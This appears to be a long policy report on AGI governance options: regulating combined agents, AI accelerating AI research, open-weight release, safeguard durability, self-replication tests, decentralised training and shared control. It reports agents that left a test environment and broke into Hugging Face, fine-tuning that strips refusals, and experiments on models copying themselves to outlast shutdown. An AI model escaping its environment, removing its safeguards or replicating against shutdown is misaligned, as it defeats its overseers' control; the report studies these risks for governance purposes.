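The regulator would then have to test the group of specialists as well as each member. Testing every possible group is impractical. Fifty specialists can form 230,300 different groups of four, and testing each one for an hour, one after another, would take 26 years. The regulator could instead test only the groups that people use, starting with those that handle the most varied work. It would have to repeat the tests when someone replaced the coordinator, since the same specialists might be able to do more with a new one.

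Human approval is also hard to measure. An official could count how many actions a person approved, but someone who approves 500 actions an hour spends only about seven seconds on each. The share of proposals that reviewers reject or change and the time they spend on each would be more informative. An official could also insert deliberately bad proposals and see how many the reviewers catch.

A simpler law would regulate only the coordinator. Anyone offering software that directs more than a certain number of agents would need a licence and have to submit the combined system for testing. This would cover most commercial products and need much less surveillance. However, Tomašev and colleagues think agents might combine their skills with no coordinator at all, and at OpenAI the coordinator was an agent that nobody had appointed.

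### Narrow AI that speeds up AI research

A seemingly narrow system that only writes code and runs experiments can do the main tasks in AI research. It can test ideas for better training methods, and researchers can use the ones that work to build a more general model. Drexler described this in 2019, when he thought specialised tools could together automate AI research, so that AI would keep improving AI without any single system rewriting itself.

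The best evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered 11 weeks of work inside the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR studied performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staff records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

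The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. On a simple reading, a pace that doubled would have risen by only a fifth without AI. Outsiders cannot easily settle whether Tadepalli is right to attribute more of the acceleration to research computing, because Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

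Research also includes work that a coding system cannot do. Someone still has to choose which questions to study and interpret the results, and large experiments have to wait for chips. If writing code and running experiments take up half of a project and AI makes them instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

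Anthropic's models are general, so its experience does not prove that a purely narrow system would help as much. The company's researchers may rely on Claude's broad knowledge when they ask it to plan an experiment. Even so, a government that wanted to close this route would have to restrict some coding tools or control how people used them. Both would be difficult, because the same tool can write a hospital's booking system and the code for training an AI model.

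A government could instead watch the pace of research. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. It applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause. A regulator using this test would have to measure how fast models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI.

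Even people with unusually good access disagreed about when Anthropic had crossed its threshold for accelerated progress. METR's range extends well above and below the threshold of two. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, took it to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A regulator would therefore need to set such a threshold early enough to allow for months of uncertainty.

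### Which routes a compute limit would close

A limit on training compute would restrict some of these routes much more than others. Aguirre's proposal also limits how fast a system can run, which affects different routes.

| Route | Limit on training compute | Limit on running speed |
|---|---|---|
| Skills spread from one field to others | Closes it if the limit is low and counts the original model | Little effect |
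| Tools become agents | Little effect | Limits how many agents can run together |
| Narrow systems combine | Little effect, since each part can stay below the limit | Helps only if the limit is low and covers connected systems |
| Narrow AI speeds up AI research | Delays the general model, but by less each year | Slows research if the limit is low enough |

The first limit would have to count all the compute used to train a model, at every stage. Suppose a developer takes a general model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 4 × 10^22 to turn it into a programming specialist. The extra training is about 1% of the total, so a rule that counted it alone would treat a broadly capable system as a small one. The limit would also have to be low enough to stop anyone from training the general model.

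Aguirre's running limit is probably too high to restrict combinations of agents, since all 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem could have run within it. A much larger group could be spread across several companies' data centres without any one of them exceeding the limit.

Faster research also weakens a training limit. If AI doubled the pace of work on training efficiency, the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated would become 6^2, or 36-fold, and a fixed limit would erode in half the time. A government that allowed unlimited use of coding systems would then have to lower its training limit about twice as often. Capping the computing power that companies use for research would address the cause more directly. A waiting period before companies use a new model for research would also help, provided it covered models they call coding tools.

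## Releasing model weights openly

Controlled acceleration and the hybrid approach both limit what developers may build. Supporters of open release would let developers build AGI but require them to publish the finished models, so that no single party controls the technology.

### What a developer publishes

Openness "can mean a lot of different things", notes Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI. A developer can publish any or all of a model's weights, training code and training data. Most models that people call open are only open-weight. Anyone can download the weights, usually with a technical report and software for running them, but the developer keeps the training data private. Fully open development means publishing everything others would need to rebuild the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, does this with its Olmo models, which are well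 behind the frontier.

A researcher who found that an open-weight model contained too much information about viruses would need the training data and code to trace that information to particular documents or train a version without it. Releasing the data and code could also help others build a stronger model, so full openness spreads the ability to develop AI as well as the ability to use it. The Beijing company Moonshot AI went part of the way toward full openness in July 2026, when it published the weights of its Kimi K3 model with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

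People who have the weights can run the model without sending any data to its developer. A hospital could train it further on patient records that it is not allowed to share, and could keep using the same version even if the developer later changed or withdrew the model. The largest models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. If each takes half a byte, the model fills 1.4 terabytes, and a user needs at least 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

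Nobody can undo a release of model weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone posted them publicly about a week later, and Meta's requests to take them down did not stop copies from circulating. Deliberate releases spread much further. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, which would keep working even if Alibaba deleted its originals.

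### The case for openness

If one company owned the only AGI, it could decide who used it, set the price and suddenly change how the system behaved. A government that controlled the company would have the same power over its own citizens and other countries. Publishing the weights removes much of that power, because any business or university with enough chips can offer the same model. Users can then switch suppliers if theirs raises prices or closes their account. Treaties and licensing laws, by contrast, tend to leave the most capable systems with a few approved companies, so everyone else has to trust those companies and the officials who supervise them.

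Outsiders can also study a published model in ways that its developer may not have thought of or may not want. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on open weights for some of its research into how models work. People can also fix a harmful behavior by training the model further, but these fixes spread less reliably than fixes to ordinary software because nobody can make the holders of old copies update them.

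The main benefit for poorer countries is lower cost. Using Kimi K3 over the internet cost a third as much as using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. A country could also build services in its own languages without depending on an American or Chinese company to keep them running.

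Finally, open weights give defenders the same tools as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, calls that overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't adapt within the week it can take a ransomware gang to change its tactics. Barnett and Scher are also pessimistic, because biological weapons look much easier to develop than to defend against. Equal access seems to help defenders with skilled staff, such as Hugging Face, more than it helps others.

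### Who publishes models now

Meta was the best-known American supporter of open release, but it has become more selective. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "the path forward" for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and in April 2026 the company released its Muse Spark model without the weights. OpenAI moved a little the other way. Altman said in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, and in August it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, though it still keeps its strongest models closed.

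Chinese companies now lead in open weights. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that they built four of the five best open-weight models. Xinhua, a state news agency, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the year to July, and presents them as an answer to a Western "oligopoly". Commercial motives are at least as important as challenging that oligopoly. BOFIT explains that developers give models away to gain market share, then sell cloud computing and support to the businesses that use them. They also withhold the weights of some models. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but offers others, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as an online service.

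This makes openness less dependable than its supporters might hope. A company that publishes weights to win customers may stop once it has those customers, and Meta, a leading supporter of openness, changed course quickly.

### How far open models lag behind

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its index combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

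That is a lenient standard. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch also thinks its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds the same difference between public and private tests.

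Other evaluators have measured hacking ability separately. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. One of the networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a February model on the short tasks and a model from the previous November on the simulated networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of a closed model from February.

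| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter standard |
| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability and hacking | About 6 months in general, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

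When a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, the lag gives defenders roughly four to seven months' warning before anyone can download a model with the same ability and no working safeguards. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos in April 2026, so with that lag an open equivalent would appear between August and November. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump in ability, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

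Half a year is enough time for a large software company to fix its most serious flaws, but not for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years or a government that wants to build a vaccine factory. Defenders can use the time only if they have access to the closed model or to someone who does. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the warning time has become shorter.

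### Whether safeguards survive release

In the last stages of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, and someone with the weights can train the refusals away. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, removed them from what was then Meta's largest Llama 3 model in 30 minutes on a single chip. AISI had little need to do the same when it tested recent open models, because their safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, though it may resist manipulation better than other Chinese open models.

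Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues trained models whose safeguards survived thousands of steps of hostile retraining in their tests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues later found that small changes to the attack could defeat that method and another like it. They concluded that such tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

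Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start works better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects and withstood retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

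Filtering dangerous material out of training data has two important limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also removes knowledge more easily than skill. A developer can drop papers about particular viruses and lose little, but a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned most of what it needs to attack software. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. There is no obvious set of documents that a developer could exclude to remove that ability and still have a useful programming assistant.

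OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that its safeguards would fail. Before the model's release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained a version of it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. This version was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. It was slightly better than existing open models at some biology tasks but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to release the weights.

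This is the right kind of test because it measures what a determined misuser could achieve, rather than whether the published model refuses harmful requests. But it covers only what one team achieved with the methods of mid-2025. Someone could retrain the same weights years later with better methods and tools, and OpenAI could not withdraw the weights.

### Copies nobody can watch

A company that keeps a model's weights private can monitor how people use the model. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It banned the accounts, warned the organisations affected and later published a report on the attacks. The group had already broken into a few of its targets, so monitoring did not prevent all the harm, but it allowed Anthropic to end that use of the model and alert other people to the method.

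If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, there would have been no account to ban. The victims might have noticed the break-ins without learning that an AI had carried them out. A company that rents out computing power can still cut off a customer it suspects, which gives some control over models as large as Kimi K3. That control weakens as the same abilities reach smaller models that people can run at home.

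Government oversight has a similar gap. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not yet cover open ones.

### Agents without an owner

An agent that could copy itself and pay for its own computing might keep running after its owner tried to stop it, or without any owner. It would need its weights, a computer that could run them, money to pay for the computer or stolen access to it, and a way to recover when people shut copies down.

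In 2025 Sid Black and colleagues at AISI tested these abilities separately with RepliBench, a set of 65 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed more than half the tasks in 15 groups at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in only nine groups. Models could rent cloud computing and copy weights out of poorly protected systems, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI later reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although it thought models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

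Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported more alarming results. They told 32 AI systems to make working copies of themselves, and 11 succeeded, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. But these systems already had access to their own weights and to suitable hardware, so they only had to copy files and start a program, which is an ordinary computing task. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could survive on the open internet while people looked for it.

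Open release makes one of the steps trivial, because a model can download its own weights from a public website instead of having to steal them from a company that guards them. The remaining steps depend mostly on money and security. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 18 that Kimi K3 needs would cost about $26,000 a month, which an agent would have to earn or steal. A model that runs on one H100 would need about $1,440 a month.

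There is much less evidence that a model would try this without instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left their test environment on their own initiative, but their main aim was not to keep themselves running. But a person could give an open-weight agent the goal of keeping itself running, as a criminal scheme or a prank, so the danger does not depend entirely on models acquiring that goal themselves.

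### Compared with what attackers already have

Supporters of openness reply that critics should count only the risk a release adds. If someone can already find the same information in a library, or trick a closed model into giving it, banning the open model protects nobody. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and found that many studies of misuse had never compared open models with the internet or other existing tools. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss made that comparison, and its results support the argument for a model no better than those already available.

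The argument that attackers could get the same help elsewhere is weaker for agents. A library only gives an attacker facts, whereas GLM-5.3 produced the Firefox attacks itself. Tricking a closed model is not an equal alternative either, because its owner can fix the weakness, close the attacker's account or tell the police.

The baseline for comparison also shifts with each release. Suppose every new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth of its previous value. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times its starting value. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, or with the capabilities that defenders can currently handle.

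The added-risk test supports allowing most open releases, since most models are no more dangerous than those already available. But it doesn't support releasing the first open model that crosses a dangerous threshold, which is the release a safety policy most needs to get right.

### The unilateralist's curse

Many developers will each decide whether to make that first release. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own judgement, the action happens as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, even if all of them mean well and the average estimate is correct.

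Suppose 20 developers each have a model that would be too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 64%. To bring that down to 5%, each developer would have to reduce its chance of error to about 0.25%. The same calculation applies to five laboratories that each make the decision for four models.

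Real developers are not fully independent, because they read the same research and run similar tests. If they always made the same mistakes, the risk would be only 5%. Few organisations can build a model near the frontier, and a second release of much the same model adds little harm. The true risk probably lies well between the two extremes, but it rises as more developers become able to release such a model.

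Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that members of such a group give weight to one another's views. If a developer is about to publish and learns that several competent rivals have held back similar models, it should treat this as evidence that it may have missed something. A formal rule could require a second developer to agree before a release. If two of the 20 had to make the same mistake, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 64% to 26%.

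Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If each developer had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would block it. But developers can release a safe model later if they wrongly held it back, whereas they cannot retrieve a dangerous one after release. This justifies some bias towards waiting when the possible harm is catastrophic, though not for the ordinary models that make up most open releases. Supporters of decentralised training, in which many owners build a model together, would have to solve the same problem before training began.

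### China's draft export rules

China's government may make many of these decisions. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts expected the rules to change as Chinese models approached the frontier. Reuters also reported that month that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

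On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes how the draft treats different kinds of access:

| How a foreign user gets the technology | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or other online service | Outside the controls |
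| From an open release or paper that is already public | Outside the controls |
| From a new open-source export of listed technology | Simplified licensing |
| Through a restricted model deployed abroad | Covered by the controls |

The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defence and core government work. The draft would also ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3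 Weights Go Public* (2026).

Anyone could download GLM-5.3 that same month. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so the published weights would seem to fall outside the new rules despite the model's hacking ability. The exemption is realistic, since no licence could recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it limits the controls to models that companies have not yet released.

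The government does not appear to want to end open releases. The public comment period on the draft closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. According to ChinaTechNews, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters.

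If the final rules keep this form, a Chinese laboratory that wanted to publish a listed technology would need official approval as well as its own confidence that the model was safe. Because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, this second check could considerably reduce the unilateralist's curse. It would also give one government some control over what the rest of the world can download, which open release is supposed to prevent. Officials would judge models by China's security interests, so they could approve one that endangered people elsewhere or block one that threatened only China's commercial lead.

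## Decentralised training and governance of AGI

Open release leaves the public dependent on the few companies able to train a large model, and on the governments that decide what those companies may publish. Supporters of decentralised development want many independent owners to train a model together over the internet and then govern it together. Start-ups and volunteers have already trained sizeable models this way, none of them near the frontier, but shared governance of an AGI is still mostly a plan.

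### Training without a single data centre

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips must combine their changes to the weights several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Cables inside a data centre can carry that traffic, but home connections cannot. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed.

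In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way round this called DiLoCo. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The sites then average their changes. In its simplest form, the update is

new weights = old weights − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

Here R is the number of sites, and each Δ is the old weights minus one site's new weights. The number α sets the size of the update. If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models.

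Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and the change to each parameter takes two bytes, so a full set of changes is 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 27 minutes at 100 megabits a second, roughly the global median speed according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*. If the sites share their changes after every 10-second step, the chips work only 0.6% of the time. If they share every 500 steps, the chips work for 83 minutes between transfers, or about 76% of the time. Compressing the changes to a quarter of their size raises that share to 93%.

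The sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, which makes the final model slightly worse. Douillard's team found only a small loss when sites synchronised every 500 steps, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

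Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compressed the changes much further. For every 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants added what they left out to their next update. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged changes for about 70 seconds, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

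Because anyone could join, the project also needed protection against bad contributions. Software called a validator tested a sample of contributions by measuring how well the model predicted text before and after applying each one. It penalised participants whose contributions improved predictions more on random text than on their assigned text, a sign that they had copied someone else's work.

Another method splits the model itself. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which each participant held one stage of the model and passed its results to the next participant. Owners of consumer graphics cards could therefore help train a model too large for any one of their machines. The run was 63% as efficient as a run on H100s in a data centre.

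### The largest runs so far

The table's training compute estimates use the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per training token. The last column compares each run with GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | How far below GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites at once | 16,000 times |
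| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only | 3,300 times |
| Covenant-72B (Templar, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, up to 20 at once | 2,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 computers | 36,000 times |

The older runs were closer to the frontier of their day. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less training compute than models such as xAI's Grok 4. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP, which is less than about 210 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

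Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers. So Covenant-72B was a large advance for decentralised training, but it only matched a model almost three years old.

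TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the start-up Macrocosmos has since trained a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, on 48 A100 chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of centralised training. However, training it on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or two and a half years on those chips at peak speed. Orion-100B is therefore probably a test of the method rather than a fully trained rival to Covenant-72B.

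Reinforcement learning may suit scattered computers better than pretraining does, because each computer can attempt a task separately and send back the results. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. But it trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether that growth could continue, Epoch AI looked at the resources other networks had gathered. At its peak, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home had enough computing power for a 100-day run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data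 centre capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run. Epoch AI concludes that much larger decentralised runs are technically feasible, but that decentralised networks are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

Cost also limits who can take part, and a network that lets anyone join can still be too expensive for nearly everyone. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* puts the cost of the eight chips each Covenant participant needed at about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month.

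### Goertzel's case for a network without an owner

Goertzel has worked on decentralised AGI since 2017 at SingularityNET, which he founded. In 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain jointly, and its users pay and often vote with digital tokens. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) quotes the alliance's aim of creating "decentralized Artificial Superintelligence". Ocean Protocol left in October 2025, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*.

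The programme has two main parts. Hyperon is software that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and with programs that improve by trial and selection. ASI Chain is a blockchain intended to run Hyperon on computers around the world.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, Goertzel argues that the pause Anthropic wants would work only if AGI needed huge data centres that inspectors could find. He expects Hyperon to run on ordinary computers, which would make the pause unenforceable. He also rejects OpenAI's plan to favour defensive uses, because anyone holding a model's weights can retrain it to remove that bias. In his view, AGI will spread whatever governments do, so the useful question is which kind of network would be safest.

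Goertzel says the answer depends on seven conditions: whether AGI needs giant data centres, whether people can see what it is doing, how suddenly it improves, whether someone can run a separate copy, whether the network stays ahead of such copies, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and who governs it. He thinks Hyperon does well on most of them. People could read its reasoning steps, and each new participant would add to its shared knowledge, so a stolen copy would fall behind.

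He admits this might not be enough against biological weapons. A copy with a tenth of the network's intelligence might still help terrorists make a deadly virus, and nobody can recall a virus after its release. But he thinks secrecy at large companies offers little protection either, because spies and rivals would eventually learn how their systems work.

In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira asked how a balance among many superhuman systems would work. Goertzel replied that the most dangerous period would come earlier, between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence. He sees two realistic options for that period: many groups each have their own AGI, or Trump, Xi and Putin each control one. He thinks a benevolent world government is out of reach in the next few years. Supporters of an international treaty would object that rivals can limit AI without a world government,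 as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles.

### Cryptographic laterality

A thief who copied the network could remove its good intentions and keep its intelligence. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes to prevent this with "cryptographic laterality", which would spread a crucial part of the system over many computers so that no single one ever held all of that part.

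The method relies on secret sharing. To hide the number 7, for example, a program could give three computers the numbers 4, 6 and 7, which add up to 17, and the last digit is the secret. Any two computers that pool their shares learn nothing about the secret, because the third share could be any digit. The three can also calculate with hidden numbers. To add two secrets, each computer adds its own two shares, and the totals are shares of the answer. More complex versions, known as multiparty computation, can run whole programs this way.

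Goertzel would protect the part of Hyperon that chooses the next step of reasoning, which he considers the hardest part of logic-based AI. The system would learn from experience in many fields which steps tend to work. The computers would jointly work out the next step and reveal only that. Most other reasoning would run unencrypted, since encryption is slow. The aim is that

capability of the best stolen copy < danger threshold < capability of the whole network

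where the "stolen copy" includes anything a thief could extract or rebuild with a given budget and amount of time.

The largest remaining weakness is distillation, in which someone collects the network's answers over a long time and uses them to train an imitation. Goertzel would limit and monitor queries, and keep the controller changing so that imitations went out of date. An attacker might also create enough fake participants to activate the controller, or find a single log file that recorded it unencrypted. The protection would be weak at first, before the network had learned much that a thief could not reproduce. It also would not stop an authorised group from using the system for harm.

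*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a similar way to train and run an ordinary neural network without any participant ever having its full weights. The participants keep changing their parts of the model in ways that cancel out, as if one doubled the numbers it sent and the next halved them on arrival. Parts stolen at different times therefore do not fit together.

Both ideas address the problem that nobody can recall published weights, but they give up some of the benefits of openness. If nobody holds the weights, outside researchers cannot examine them and a hospital could not keep its own copy. Decentralised training also does not by itself prevent copying. For example, Covenant AI published Covenant-72B under an open licence, so anyone can download and alter it.

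### What SingularityNET has built

On 8 December 2026, SingularityNET opened a public test version of ASI Chain and an invitation-only trial of Omega Hive with 100 initial places. Omega Hive lets people work with teams of AI agents that combine Hyperon's memory and reasoning with a language model. When an agent makes a mistake, a user can trace the belief behind it to its source and correct that belief. One agent has worked alongside about 60 researchers since February.

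This is some evidence for Goertzel's claim that people could inspect the system's reasoning, although a language model still does much of the work and is no easier to inspect than any other. Goertzel says Omega Hive is not yet human-level AGI. He also told Shapira that a breakthrough to AGI would probably require training the language model differently. An AGI that runs on ordinary computers, a network that outpaces its copies, and cryptographic laterality are all still proposals. Goertzel has a draft paper on cryptographic laterality and says the mathematics is just beginning.

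### Who could stop or correct it

A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but shutting down a model on a decentralised network may require thousands of owners to agree. If 1,000 owners each hold a full copy and each has a 99% chance of obeying a request to delete it, about ten copies will probably survive. The chance that every copy is deleted is 0.004%.

A network that used secret sharing might be easier to stop. If its controller needed 60 of 100 computers to take part, and each computer had a different owner, any 41 owners could disable the controller by refusing. But the same 41 could block an urgent repair, and the parts of the system that did not need the controller would keep running.

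DL News describes the safeguards planned for ASI Chain, which include checking what code will do before it runs, voting by token holders, and time locks, which delay approved changes. A delay gives people time to notice a malicious change, but it also holds up repairs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began cooperating within hours, so a two-day delay would have been far too long. The network could let a small committee act immediately in an emergency, but that committee would then have the central control the network is supposed to avoid.

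Goertzel replies that companies do not offer reliable control either, because outsiders cannot see what their systems are doing. He expects thousands of people watching an open network to find and repair faults faster. He also expects superintelligent systems to cooperate, since agents that share ideas can solve more problems. He believes he can show mathematically that a well-designed, compassionate AGI would probably stay compassionate as it improved itself. But he told Shapira he had not managed to convince himself that a malicious one would become kind. His optimism therefore depends on the first systems being well designed, and an off switch matters most if they are not.

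### Voting with tokens

Token voting usually gives more votes to people who own more tokens. If twenty investors own 30% of the tokens and the other voters own 20%, the twenty win whenever they agree.

A network could instead give each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens, so that 10,000 tokens carried 100 votes. But the owner could split them among 100 accounts, each with 100 tokens and 10 votes, for a total of 1,000 votes. To prevent this, someone would have to check who owned each account, and whoever did so would gain power over the result.

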